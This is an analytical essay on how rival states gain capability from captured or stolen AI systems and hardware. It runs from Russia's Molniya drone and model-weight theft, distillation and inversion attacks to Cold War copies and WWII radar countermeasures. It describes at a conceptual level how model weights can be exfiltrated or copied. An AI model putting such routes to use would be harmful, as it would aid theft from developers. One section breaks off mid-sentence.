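# Capability leakage to rival states through captured or stolen AI systems and hardware

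## What can be taken from an AI system, and what a rival can do with it

Capability leakage occurs when a rival gains a military or technical ability from something it captured, stole or copied, such as a crashed drone, a radar, a missile seeker, a computer chip or a file. Armies have studied and reused each other's lost equipment since antiquity, and the law of armed conflict generally permits this. AI systems complicate the matter because much of what makes them useful exists as data. A state that recovers one may find a machine it cannot build, a file it can duplicate in seconds, or hardware whose software ran on a server in another country. How much capability leaks depends on which of these the state has recovered and how it wants to use it.

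### Inside a captured drone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone, struck an apartment building beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Ukrainian specialists examined its wreckage and that of other Molniyas, some of them largely intact. They concluded that no human had guided the final approach, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. Operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station, and onboard software had set the aim point.

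The outermost layer of such a machine is the airframe and its sensors, here a set of video cameras. The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator. Behind the cameras was a computing module, the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars and that a captor could have ordered for itself. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Nvidia confirmed the identification from photographs. This confirmation is useful because most of the other evidence comes from officials and experts on one side of the war. Ukrainian investigators have linked the same module to four Russian weapon families, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* lists a Jetson in a fifth weapon, the Lancet-3.

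The module held the software that reads the cameras, as well as mission data, which consisted of terrain pictures the drone could use to stay on course. None of it was encrypted, so investigators could view the pictures and read the code that listed the kinds of object the drone would attack, including propane tanks.

The module must also have held model weights, the numbers set by training that determine what an AI model does. There was no radio link, so the model that recognised a propane tank had to be on board. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware reports that anyone copied the weights, though without encryption little would have prevented it.

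Some systems also carry cryptographic keys, secret numbers that a device uses to decode messages or prove its identity to a network. A drone that never transmits has little use for them. The V2U, an earlier Russian AI drone, did transmit. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and every SIM card stores such a key. Captured keys are useful until the owner notices the loss, after which the owner or the network can cancel them.

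### Training, weights and inference

The more expensive part of the system never left Russia. To see why, it helps to know how a recognition model comes about.

The model is a long calculation. Pixels go in, and a guess such as "propane tank, upper left" comes out. In between, the computer multiplies and adds the pixel values using millions of weights. In symbols, y = f(x, w), where x is the image, w the whole set of weights and y the guess. At the start the weights are arbitrary and the guesses worthless. Engineers feed in an image whose content they already know and express the error as a single number L, the loss. They then shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers L:

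w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and η is a small step size. The engineers repeat this over many labelled images until the error stops shrinking, then freeze the weights. This process is training, and running the frozen calculation on new images is inference. The drone only has to do inference in flight.

Training an AI system takes data, which stay with the developer when the system is deployed. According to Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes, cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, the makers of the Hornet, an AI-guided attack drone used by Ukraine, trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. The company Enabled Intelligence plans to train drone models on 500,000 hours of footage from the war, according to Hale (2026), *'Half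 a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. CNA's *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone* describes a smaller effort, in which developers, probably freelancers in Russia, scraped Ukrainian combat videos, sorted them into "enemy" and "friendly", and trained targeting software on them.

A captured drone carries its model's weights, which retain what the model learned from its training footage, but not the footage itself. However, the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns of inversion attacks, in which an attacker gives a model many inputs and reconstructs some of its training data from the responses.

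The wreck also lacks the training code, the factory and the engineers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a developer can isolate weights as a separate digital object, but the know-how behind them is scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. As a measure of that know-how's value, the study reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A thief who takes only the weights gets the result of that progress up to the day of the theft and some clues to the methods, but not the people who will make the next improvements.

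A captured platform may not contain the AI model it uses, because many military AI systems rely on models that run on distant servers. Samuel White, a scholar of military law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *From War Booty to War Learning* (2026) that such a platform may contain only a fraction of the capability. Conversely, soldiers who overrun a command post with its servers may capture several deployable models but no weapon.

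### Why a file copies and a radar does not

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core intelligence. They are stored as a list of numbers in a fixed order. A recogniser with ten million weights, at two bytes each, would take up 20 megabytes, about as much as a handful of phone photographs. A copy is identical to the original and performs the same on suitable hardware, and further copies are just as easy to make. The owner still has the file, so may never learn that someone else has it.

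Model weights are much easier to duplicate than fixed hardware, meaning physical devices whose abilities are largely set when they leave the factory. A state that captures a radar has only that one. To make a second, it has to obtain the materials, make the parts to the right tolerances, assemble them and tune the whole device, which amounts to rebuilding a good part of the original owner's industry.

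Weights still need a computer to run on, but open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, show that the hardware can be modest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that countries without the hardware to train a model can download a smaller one trained elsewhere and adapt it on conventional servers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that nobody can recall weights after release. Stolen weights can be run, adapted and kept in the same way as published ones.

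White suggests that a captured model's military value may grow exponentially after capture, because the new owner can retrain it on fresh data or move it into different kinds of weapons. He gives no example of this, and there is reason to doubt it for small recognition models. The National Academies' committee stresses that shifts in data, such as those caused by a new landscape or a dirty sensor, can easily degrade such models. A model tuned to Ukrainian petrol stations as seen through a Russian camera would need a lot of retraining before Ukraine could use it, and a captor with the data for that retraining could probably train its own model instead. The developers of ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition unit, trained its software on publicly available data, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. White's argument is stronger where training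 is too expensive for the captor to have done itself.

### How things get lost

A rival that captures a system on the battlefield gets whatever the owner deployed, in whatever condition it is recovered. Battlefield capture includes recovery after accidents, such as the malfunction that let Iran recover a US Navy Dive-LD underwater drone in 2026. A defector sometimes brings a machine, and can also explain things that a rival couldn't learn from wreckage.

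Insiders can also leak information without malice, through a careless conversation or a conference talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human-intelligence routes, including these, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill, from amateurs to the most capable states. Network intrusion is particularly well suited to stealing weights because they are stored as files on servers. The National Academies' committee, writing for the US Air Force, thought that familiar weaknesses in software, suppliers, staff and networks often matter more than newer attacks specific to AI.

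The Molniya's Jetson, an American computing module, reached Russia by diversion from retail sale. Nvidia says it does not sell the module in Russia, but resellers stock it widely and the company cannot track each unit. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* cites US officials who regard China and Hong Kong as major transshipment points, and a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. Capability also leaked the other way when the drone crashed in Zaporizhzhia and exposed Russian targeting methods to Ukraine.

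Finally, a rival can copy capabilities from a model without obtaining its weights. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. An ordinary customer account may provide enough access.

### Copy it, use it, or counter it

Suppose Ukrainian engineers have an unexploded Molniya. They could reuse its computing module directly. The module is a standard product with open storage, so a technician could presumably wipe it and fit it to a Ukrainian drone within days. They would gain one computer worth a few hundred dollars.

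A rival could copy a captured or stolen system and produce more of them. It would need to reverse engineer the system, working out how it is made or works by taking it apart or testing it, and then set up a production line with a steady supply of parts. Staff at a Ukrainian defence ministry institution that dismantles Russian weapons say that reconstructing a technology can take months or years, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*. Some electronic components remain nearly impossible to decipher without proprietary information, which manufacturers are often unwilling to share.

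The captors could also look for a countermeasure, meaning equipment or tactics that make the drone less effective. They need to find only one weakness, which doesn't require a drone factory or a complete understanding of the drone. If the software looks for propane tanks, for example, people can disguise the tanks. By late August people in Zaporizhzhia had propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. It is unclear whether the idea came from the captured code, since Russia had been testing the drones there since May and the attacks alone might have suggested it.

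Plastic sheeting is an easy case. The institution's researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, while Russia can introduce further modifications after two or three, so between one and three new modifications can appear before the countermeasure to the old one is ready. Early warning alone does not eliminate this delay. In 2025 the institution received an intact Geran-3, a jet-powered attack drone that had run out of fuel and landed in sand. It carried a camera and a modem that let drones relay signals to one another. The researchers could not tell from one aircraft whether Russia would build such drones in quantity. By the summer of 2026 jet-powered drones were attacking Kyiv daily.

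Russia has met a different obstacle with the Hornet drone. Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym* reports that Russian analysts compiled a complete study of the drone from wreckage and learned that its control link shares frequencies with Russian military radios. Broadband jamming would therefore disrupt Russian troops' radios as well, so understanding the link did not give Russia a practical way to jam it.

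### What the public record can show

Russian military commentator Yuri Knutov gives a different account of the Hornet in Mail.ru's *Кнутов раскрыл секрет дронов ВСУ с искусственным интеллектом*. He claims that Russian forces used electronic warfare to seize and land one, studied it and worked out how to counter it. He gives no evidence, but he may still be right, because a state with a working countermeasure has good reason to keep it secret. A public demonstration would show the drone's makers what to change.

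Owners, unlike captors, have a motive to play down what was lost. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* reports that the US Navy called the lost Dive-LD an old, defective vehicle with no classified sensors, while Iranian embassies joked online about handing it to their reverse engineers. Even candid disclosures serve a purpose. Ukraine's military intelligence publishes the foreign parts it finds in order to tighten sanctions, as its statement in ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026) shows, so its disclosures contain excellent parts lists but very little about what Ukraine has learned to defeat.

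States hide both their losses and their gains, so each kind of evidence misses something different. Historical captures can be traced from the loss to the copy or countermeasure that followed, because archives have opened and participants have talked, but the captured machines consisted mostly of hardware. Reports of recent battlefield losses describe what is inside current systems, but they usually come from one belligerent and seldom cover what resulted from the loss. Laboratory experiments establish what an attacker can extract from a device under stated conditions, not whether any state has done so. Known thefts from AI developers prove that theft happens, but they are not a reliable guide to how often, since the best thieves go undetected. Security assessments are expert judgement about attacks that mostly have not come to light. Scholarship on imitation offers long-run patterns drawn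 from older technologies. A calculation that compares hardware with weights can show which assumptions most affect the answer, but it can't show whether they are true. All this evidence is most likely to miss successes that stayed secret, such as a copied file whose owner never noticed or a countermeasure that a state is saving for a war.

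## Captured weapons and computers that were copied in the Cold War

The Soviet Union copied foreign technology throughout the Cold War, and memoirs and declassified files show how it made a few of those copies, from the original object to the finished product. The best known are copies of an American bomber, an American missile and a family of American computers. The copiers had to work out far more for themselves in some of these cases than in others.

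### The B-29 and the Tu-4

The B-29 Superfortress was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. Its development cost about $3 billion, more than the atomic bomb project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union asked for B-29s under Lend-Lease, the American programme of wartime aid, but Washington refused. In the second half of 1944, three B-29s made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese-held territory, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, kept the aircraft.

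The Soviet Union already had a very large aircraft industry, but it built simple machines. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* puts Soviet strength in spring 1945 at up to 15,000 operational aircraft, of which perhaps 32 were serviceable four-engine bombers. The designer Andrei Tupolev was working on a modern replacement, the "64", with a planned range of 6,500 km carrying four tonnes of bombs, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The project was behind schedule and lacked bombing and navigation equipment. On 22 June 1945 Stalin cancelled it and ordered an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. Tupolev thought this foolhardy, but Stalin had a sound reason for insisting on an exact copy. If one factory makes a pump slightly heavier, another has to strengthen the bracket that holds it, and a third has to rebalance the wing.

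Tupolev's team took one bomber apart, kept the second intact for reference and sent the third for flight tests. They measured, photographed and weighed about 105,000 parts and analysed what each was made of. The plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were the hardest to analyse. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings. Tupolev then divided the work among 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes, many of which had never made anything like the part they received. He first inspected the bomber in July 1945 and the first copy left the factory in February 1947, so they had to reproduce more than 5,000 parts a month. Those who missed deadlines had to explain why to Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project for Stalin and had run the secret police.

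Soviet engineers had trouble matching the B-29's aluminium sheet. Its standard skin was one sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 mm) thick, but Soviet mills rolled only metric sheet. A 1.8 mm panel was 13 per cent heavier than the original, while a thinner panel was lighter but weaker. The engineers therefore had to calculate the load on each part before choosing its thickness, and the skin of the finished aircraft varied between 0.8 and 1.8 mm. They kept the total weight within about one per cent of the B-29's. To do that, they had to redo a good part of Boeing's structural calculations, which they could not recover by measuring the aircraft.

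Soviet engineers also avoided copying where they could. The engine designer Arkadiy Shvetsov persuaded Tupolev to use a Shvetsov engine, which drew on years of Soviet experience with engines built under licence from Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines. Soviet 23 mm cannon replaced the machine guns. Nobody in the Soviet Union could make the oversized tyres, so agents bought them abroad as war surplus.

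The fire-control system, in which analogue computers aimed remote gun turrets, surprised Western observers more than any other part. They had assumed Soviet industry could not build it, but a team under I. I. Toropov reproduced it. An analogue computer of that period calculated through the arrangement of its circuits and moving parts, so engineers who copied the hardware accurately enough also copied the calculation.

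The copy, known as the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Western observers at the Moscow air show that August saw three and took them for the missing B-29s, until a passenger version flew past behind them. The passenger version was airworthy only because Tupolev's team had fitted it with parts from the dismantled American bomber. Early Tu-4s had overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend, which delayed regular service until 1948 and 1949. Some of these faults came from the American design. "Our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones," Vladimir Rigmant of the Tupolev Museum said, according to CBS News' *Piece By Piece*.

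By 1950 the Soviet Union had deployed more than 270 Tu-4s, and it eventually built about 850. A Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test in October 1951. The aircraft could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight, and jet fighters soon proved able to shoot down bombers of this generation in the Korean War. The Soviet air force began dismantling the fleet in 1954, about five years after the fleet became fully operational.

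It is harder to say how much time the copying saved. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union would have had no means of delivering its nuclear weapons for many years. That seems a little strong, since Tupolev was already designing a bomber of similar size and later designed good jet bombers. Copying probably saved the most time on the electronics and pressurised cabins, where Soviet industry was furthest behind. The programme also forced hundreds of suppliers to learn new alloys, tolerances and methods, which Smithsonian magazine treats as its more lasting result. The Soviet Union gained that part of the capability by doing the work itself, with the captured aircraft as a guide.

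### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile that originally weighed 155 pounds, was a much smaller job to copy. In September 1958, Taiwanese pilots used it against Chinese MiG-17s in the first combat kills by guided air-to-air missiles. One of the missiles failed to explode and, in the usual account, stuck in a MiG whose pilot flew it home.

The physicist Bill McLean had designed the Sidewinder missile at a US Navy test station in the California desert. Smithsonian magazine's *Sidewinder* describes how the missile's seeker worked. A spinning mirror behind a transparent nose reflected infrared radiation from the target's jet exhaust onto a lead sulphide photocell, which conducted electricity better when infrared light fell on it. A patterned disc in front of the cell chopped the light into pulses, and their timing showed the direction in which the target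 lay off centre. The electronics used this signal to keep turning the mirror, which was mounted as a gyroscope, towards the heat.

The clever part was what the missile did with the mirror's motion. Two ships are on a collision course if each sees the other at an unchanging bearing while the distance shrinks. A missile can use the same fact by turning whenever the bearing changes:

a = N · V · dλ/dt

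Here a is the sideways acceleration the missile should produce, λ is the angle of the line from missile to target, dλ/dt is the speed at which that line rotates, V is the speed at which the two are closing, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. When the line stops rotating, the missile flies straight and hits. The rule steers the missile toward where the target is going. A simple heat-seeker can apply it approximately without measuring distance or speed, because the gyroscope supplies the rotation rate and the designer can build a fixed value for N · V into the hardware.

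All of this fitted into "seven vacuum tubes and five moving parts", according to Tom Amlie, who worked on the missile. Even the device that stopped it from rolling was mechanical, a set of notched wheels on the tail fins that the airflow spun. An engineer with a complete Sidewinder could therefore see nearly everything that made it work. Amlie considered its American competitor, the radar-guided Falcon, complicated almost beyond description, and it would presumably have taken a captor far longer to understand.

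Soviet engineers also knew what problems the Sidewinder solved because they had been trying to solve them too. The Soviet Union already had an air-to-air missile in service, the K-5, which followed a radar beam. Since 1955 it had also been developing the larger K-8, one version of which used a Soviet infrared seeker.

The Soviet Union had difficulty getting a captured Sidewinder missile from China. According to *MAOISM GOES GLOBAL*, a chapter from a biography of Mao, the Chinese told Soviet officials that they could not find it. Sergei Khrushchev, the Soviet leader's son and a missile engineer, recalled that in February 1959 his father responded by withholding the instructions for a ballistic missile he had promised China, and the Chinese promptly produced the Sidewinder. They had taken it apart, however, and the guidance system was missing.

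If that is right, the Soviet engineers must have got the seeker some other way or at some later date. Smithsonian magazine says they worked from stolen plans, which they followed so closely that their copy, the K-13, carried the American part numbers. The Swedish colonel Stig Wennerström, who passed information about the Sidewinder to Moscow, could plausibly have stolen the plans. Known Soviet accounts credit only the missile that came from China. The part numbers could have come from either source, since manufacturers mark both parts and drawings. The engineers could easily have used both, the missile to see what the finished parts looked like and the plans to learn how to make them. In that case, the K-13 is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests of what a captor can do with an object alone.

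The copy, the K-13, entered limited service in 1960, and an improved version followed in 1962 and went into mass production. American engineers who later examined captured K-13s could swap parts between them and Sidewinders, and both missiles still worked. The mass-produced version's seeker, however, took about 22 seconds to settle, compared with 11 for the first K-13. The K-13 also had the Sidewinder's limits. *Raytheon (Philco/General Electric) AAM-N-7/GAR-8/AIM-9 Sidewinder* notes that the early production missile worked only from behind a target that was not manoeuvring, at ranges of 900 m to 4.8 km, and that the sun could distract it. American crews in Vietnam hit with only 16 per cent of their Sidewinders up to 1968.

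By 1982 a redesigned Sidewinder could attack from any direction and hit its target more than 80 per cent of the time. Soviet engineers also improved the K-13, their copy of the Sidewinder, but no version could attack from all directions. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, later chief engineer of the bureau that made the K-13, still called the Sidewinder "a university offering a course in missile construction technology", referring to production methods as much as to the missile itself.

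China had the Sidewinder before the Soviet Union did but fielded its copy later. It obtained K-13 technology from the Soviet Union in 1962 as part of a deal for fighter aircraft, and began deploying its own version, the PL-2, after successful tests in 1967, nine years after it first obtained a Sidewinder. The Soviet Union took two to four years, working from the same missile or possibly a less complete one. China had much less industry to build on, and the Sino-Soviet split and domestic turmoil presumably added to the delay.

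Israel seized K-13 missiles in Sinai in 1967 and mounted them on its French-built Mirage fighters. The captured missiles had no known successes, and Israeli pilots preferred their cannon or Israeli missiles.

### Cloning a computer family

The largest of these copying programmes began without a capture. In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a range of computers from small to large that could all run the same programs. Most Soviet computers of the time could not run one another's programs. In the late 1960s the Soviet government and its East European allies decided to build a common family of computers, the Unified System (ES), that would be compatible with IBM's.

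Soviet engineers mainly copied the System/360's architecture, meaning the set of instructions that a program can give the machine and the way it arranges data. IBM described this in its manuals because customers needed it to write programs. Soviet engineers could design their own circuits, and IBM software would run on them as long as each instruction produced the same result. They mainly wanted the vast stock of software that Western programmers had written for the System/360, which the Soviet Union had neither the programmers nor the time to match.

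The choice was controversial from the start, because the Soviet Union had good designers. Sergei Lebedev, who opposed the cloning plan, had designed the BESM-6, which went into production in the late 1960s. It performed about a million operations a second and was not based on IBM's architecture. The first ES machines reached production in the early 1970s, about eight years after IBM's announcement. By then IBM had released the successor, the System/370.

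Copying chips was more like copying the bomber and the missile, since engineers started from an object. They could dissolve the casing of a Western chip, photograph its circuits through a microscope layer by layer, and redraw the patterns. The Soviet KR580VM80A was a functional copy of Intel's 8080 processor. However, the photographs did not show the temperatures, chemical purity or sequence of adjustments that the original factory used to get most of its chips to work. Soviet plants had to work these out themselves, and many of their chips failed.

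The historian Chris Miller argues in *Chip War* (2022) that copying condemned the Soviet industry to backwardness, and he cites a CIA study from 1985 that found Soviet copies of American processors consistently about five years late. The logic is easy to put in numbers. If the leader's chips double in transistor count every T years, a copier d years behind has chips that are worse by a factor of

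2^(d/T)

If chip performance doubles every two years and copies arrive five years late, the copier's chips are behind by a factor of about 5.7. That gap never shrinks as long as the copier waits for each new chip to appear before starting work. The delay mattered more for processors, which were already poor after five years, than for bombers, which could still carry an atomic bomb. Copying also put the best engineers to work reproducing other people's old designs, and the ES programme took money and talent from original Soviet ones.

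Several facts count against the view that copying held Soviet computing back. The Soviet Union already lagged in electronics when it chose to copy, because its factories struggled with purity and quality control, Western export controls kept out the best manufacturing equipment, and it had no consumer market to pay for enormous production runs. Soviet designers also kept producing original machines, notably the Elbrus series of large computers, and these did not catch up either. The Japanese companies Fujitsu and Hitachi adopted the same architecture as the ES but had much better factories. They built IBM-compatible mainframes in the 1970s and became serious competitors to IBM.

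The Japanese example seems to me...

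## Captured sensors and code machines that were studied for countermeasures

Copying the B-29 and the Sidewinder took the Soviet Union years, but a captor can occasionally defeat a device after learning a single number. In the autumn of 1940, the German bomber unit Kampfgruppe 100 was finding British cities at night with the X-Gerät, a radio receiver that let crews detect when they were crossing beams laid over the target. The unit then marked the target with fire bombs for the rest of the air force. British jammers were transmitting on the correct radio frequencies but had little effect. In November one of the unit's bombers crashed in England, and the British learned why from its radio equipment. The beams carried an audible tone, and a filter in the receiver let through only tones close to about 2,000 cycles per second. The British had mismeasured the pitch from the ground and were jamming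 with a tone of 1,500.

R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence for the British Air Staff, described this in a 1947 lecture, which survives, with a colleague's notes, as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*. The lecture dates the effective countermeasure to January 1941, at most about two months after the crash. The Germans switched to a different system, the Y-Gerät. Jones had already worked out its principle from an anonymous letter and one or two lucky guesses, and the British jammed it on the first night the Germans relied on it to mark a target.

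### The Bruneval raid and Window

The Würzburg was a German radar with a dish about three metres across. It measured an aircraft's position precisely enough to aim an anti-aircraft gun, and its small size made it very hard to spot from the air. Bomber Command was losing more and more aircraft to radar-directed fighters. Jones liked to work by deduction, but according to BBC History (2024) both he and the Telecommunications Research Establishment (TRE), Britain's radar laboratory, felt they needed to examine a real Würzburg. His staff eventually found a speck on an aerial photograph of the cliffs near Bruneval, in Normandy, and had to compare several photographs to make sure it wasn't dust.

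On the night of 27 February 1942, about 120 British troops parachuted in to capture parts of a German Würzburg radar. Flight Sergeant C. W. H. Cox, an RAF radio mechanic who had never seen a Würzburg, took it apart in the dark and under fire. Two of the raiders were killed and six were captured. The rest sailed home with one of the German operators and the radar's transmitter, receiver, pulse-generating circuits and part of its aerial, leaving only the display behind, by the usual account.

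*Report on Jamming and Counter-Jamming Measures* (1941) starts from the premise that jamming an enemy's radar requires knowing the characteristics of its signals. From a safe distance, British receivers could detect the frequency a Würzburg was using on a given night, but not how far its operators could change it. The captured parts showed that the set could be tuned over a wide range, so its operators could avoid noise broadcast on one frequency by switching to another.

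Window, the countermeasure that Britain eventually used, avoided this problem. It consisted of strips of metallised paper, which bombers dropped in bundles. A strip reflects radio waves best when it is half a wavelength long. The Würzburg worked at about 560 million cycles per second, so the right length was

L ≈ c / 2f = (3 × 10⁸) / (2 × 5.6 × 10⁸) ≈ 0.27 m

where c is the speed of light and f the frequency. A strip tumbling at random has an average radar cross-section, a measure of how large it looks to the radar, of about 0.15 times the square of the wavelength, or 0.043 square metres here. A bundle of 2,000 therefore looks like 86 square metres of target, which is roughly what a four-engined bomber looks like. Strips also reflect well at frequencies somewhat above and below the ideal one, so an operator had to retune a long way to escape them.

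British scientists had developed Window before they examined the radar captured at Bruneval. The RAF then held it back for more than a year, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* notes, and first used it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943, seventeen months after the raid. The main worry was that the Germans would copy the idea at once and drop strips over Britain, whose own radars were just as vulnerable. In December 1942 an intercepted message revealed that the Germans already knew of the principle and were afraid to use it themselves. Even so, Jones and his allies spent at least another six months arguing for its use, and the matter went to Churchill. The captured parts strengthened the case for Window over ordinary jamming, but they had no bearing on how much Britain itself stood to lose, which was theRAF's reason for delay.

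British intelligence also could not tell from the hardware what the Germans were using it for. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, part of an official history of the Canadian air force, says that British intelligence did not fully understand the Würzburg's role in guiding fighters until it found sets around night-fighter bases in Belgium, the Scheldt estuary and Denmark. By May 1942 its officers had worked out that each German controller handled one interception at a time, inside a fixed box of sky. Bomber Command responded by sending its aircraft through a few boxes in a dense stream. On 30 May it flew 1,047 sorties against Cologne, and the defenders managed only 25 ground-controlled interceptions while hundreds of pilots and radar operators sat idle. This countermeasure came three months after Bruneval and owed very little to the captured parts. Jones thought that among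 the most vital clues was a map of searchlights and radars that a Belgian agent stole from a German officer's hut.

The historian Boff, in *What did Britain really gain from the daring 1942 Bruneval raid?*, sees little reduction in Bomber Command's casualties from the raid. That seems right for the first seventeen months, when the most useful countermeasure, radar-reflecting strips called Window, was kept in storage. The RAF lost only 12 of 791 bombers over Hamburg on the first night it used Window, but it could probably have worked out the right strip length from intercepted signals alone. The raid's clearer technical legacy is Carpet, a jammer that British and American engineers could set to the Würzburg radar's range of frequencies. American bombers began carrying it in late 1943.

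TRE also learned that the set was modular, which let poorly trained crews repair it quickly. Its receiver was closely matched to the length of the radar's pulses, which makes faint echoes easier to detect. The theory behind this became widely known only years later. However, according to a modern preface to TRE's *Final Technical Report on the German RDF Equipment Captured at Bruneval*, some of the report's details are wrong, and the captured operator may have supplied false or distorted information.

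The Germans first responded to the raid by putting barbed wire around their radar stations, which made the stations easier to see from the air. They responded much better to Window, by letting fighters hunt freely over the burning city, where crews could see bombers against the light of fires, searchlights and flares and no longer needed a controller on the ground. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* quotes a German radar operator who credits his crew's victories over Berlin that August entirely to this method. Of the 622 bombers that went to Berlin on 31 August, 47 (7.6 per cent) did not return. Window still gave some protection, since stragglers outside the cloud of strips suffered most, but its spectacular success had lasted about a month.

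German engineers also modified the radars. The echo from a moving object shifts in frequency by 2v/λ, where v is the object's speed towards or away from the radar and λ is the wavelength. The shift is about 370 cycles per second for a bomber at 100 metres per second, and perhaps a tenth of that for foil drifting in a light wind. Circuits that picked out the larger shift could help an operator find the aircraft among the foil.

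British fears of retaliation were partly justified. German bombers dropped their own strips over Britain on 7 October 1943, about ten weeks after Hamburg. In January 1944 the strips seriously disrupted the radars that guided British fighters. According to the CIA text, the effects on the defence lasted until June. But the German bomber force was small by then, so Britain could use the technique it had revealed far more often than Germany could.

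### H2S and the magnetron

H2S was a British radar that drew a rough map of the ground beneath a bomber, so that crews could find a city through cloud or in the dark. To see separate features it needed a narrow beam, and the width of a beam in radians is roughly

θ ≈ λ / D

where λ is the wavelength and D the width of the aerial. At the 61 cm wavelength of the first German airborne radar, an aerial one metre wide gives a beam of about 35 degrees, which is useless for mapping. At the 9.1 cm of H2S the same aerial gives about 5 degrees.

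The cavity magnetron made it possible to generate enough power at such a short wavelength. It is a copper block with a ring of holes bored around a central chamber. A heated rod in the middle gives off electrons, and a magnet bends their paths so that they sweep past the holes. This sets up an electrical oscillation in each hole, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle produces a note. The size and shape of the holes largely determine the wavelength, so anyone who recovered the block could work out what wavelength to listen for. The owner could not change that wavelength without making new magnetrons.

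British officials argued about the risk of capture before they let H2S, a ground-mapping radar, fly over Germany. Its magnetron was built from a solid lump of copper, and explosive charges failed in tests to break it up beyond recognition. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, preferred the klystron, a more fragile valve that a small charge would wreck, but klystrons of the time produced too little power. The magnetron also promised to help aircraft find U-boats, and losing one over Germany too early might help the Germans build a warning receiver for their submarines. The RAF had already seen a captured set lead to countermeasures against Gee, a radio navigation aid. The Germans recovered the set from a downed bomber, tested it, and began jamming Gee in August 1942, about five months after its first major use.

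Bomber Command first used H2S on the night of 30 January 1943. Three nights later a Stirling bomber carrying it crashed near Rotterdam, and the set's magnetron survived. The Germans called their find the Rotterdam Gerät and ordered the electronics company Telefunken to build six replicas. The German engineer Hans Hollmann had patented a magnetron with several cavities in the 1930s, but the German armed forces had not pursued it because its frequency drifted.

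Seven months after the crash, in September 1943, the Germans introduced Naxos, a receiver that detected H2S transmissions. One version let night fighters home in on bombers that had their H2S switched on, and another warned U-boats of patrol aircraft with a related radar. A receiver of this kind doesn't need a magnetron. It needs an aerial of the right size, a detector that works at the right wavelength and an amplifier. It also has an enormous natural advantage over the radar, because the radar's signal has to travel out and back and the receiver only has to catch it on the way out. If R is the distance between them and σ the radar cross-section of the object carrying the receiver, then

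signal at the receiver / echo at the radar = 4πR² / σ

for aerials of the same effective area. For a submarine with a cross-section of 100 square metres, 20 km from the aircraft, the ratio is about 50 million. Even a crude receiver can give warning long before the radar picks up an echo.

The German copies came much later. Telefunken built a few ground-mapping sets in 1944. The FuG 240 Berlin, a night-fighter radar based on the captured magnetron, entered service in April 1945, 26 months after the crash and a few weeks before Germany surrendered. Only about 25 saw service. The countermeasure developed from the same wreck took roughly a quarter as long as the fighter radar and, unlike the radar, mattered in the war.

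Seven months was still long enough for Britain to benefit from the magnetron at sea. In the spring of 1943, aircraft with the new radar began hunting U-boats, whose warning receiver, Metox, could not detect it. The German air force had a captured magnetron in a laboratory, but a captured device is of limited use to a service that hasn't heard about it or doesn't believe what it hears, and the navy was slow to see why Metox was failing. That summer the navy came to suspect that Allied aircraft were homing on stray radiation from Metox itself, a story that a British prisoner had encouraged, and ordered crews to stop using it.

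The gains over Germany were less consistent. The Government of Canada reproduces crew guidance that describes Stettin as a clear target on H2S, Stuttgart as difficult and Berlin as too large for the usual bombing display. In the first Berlin raid of August 1943, the crews who marked the target could not fix their position by H2S, and only 5 of the 468 bombing photographs that analysts could place showed points within three miles of the aiming point. If that had been typical, it would have supported the sceptics' case for keeping the magnetron out of bombers for longer. But H2S worked much better against ports such as Hamburg, because coastlines show up well on it.

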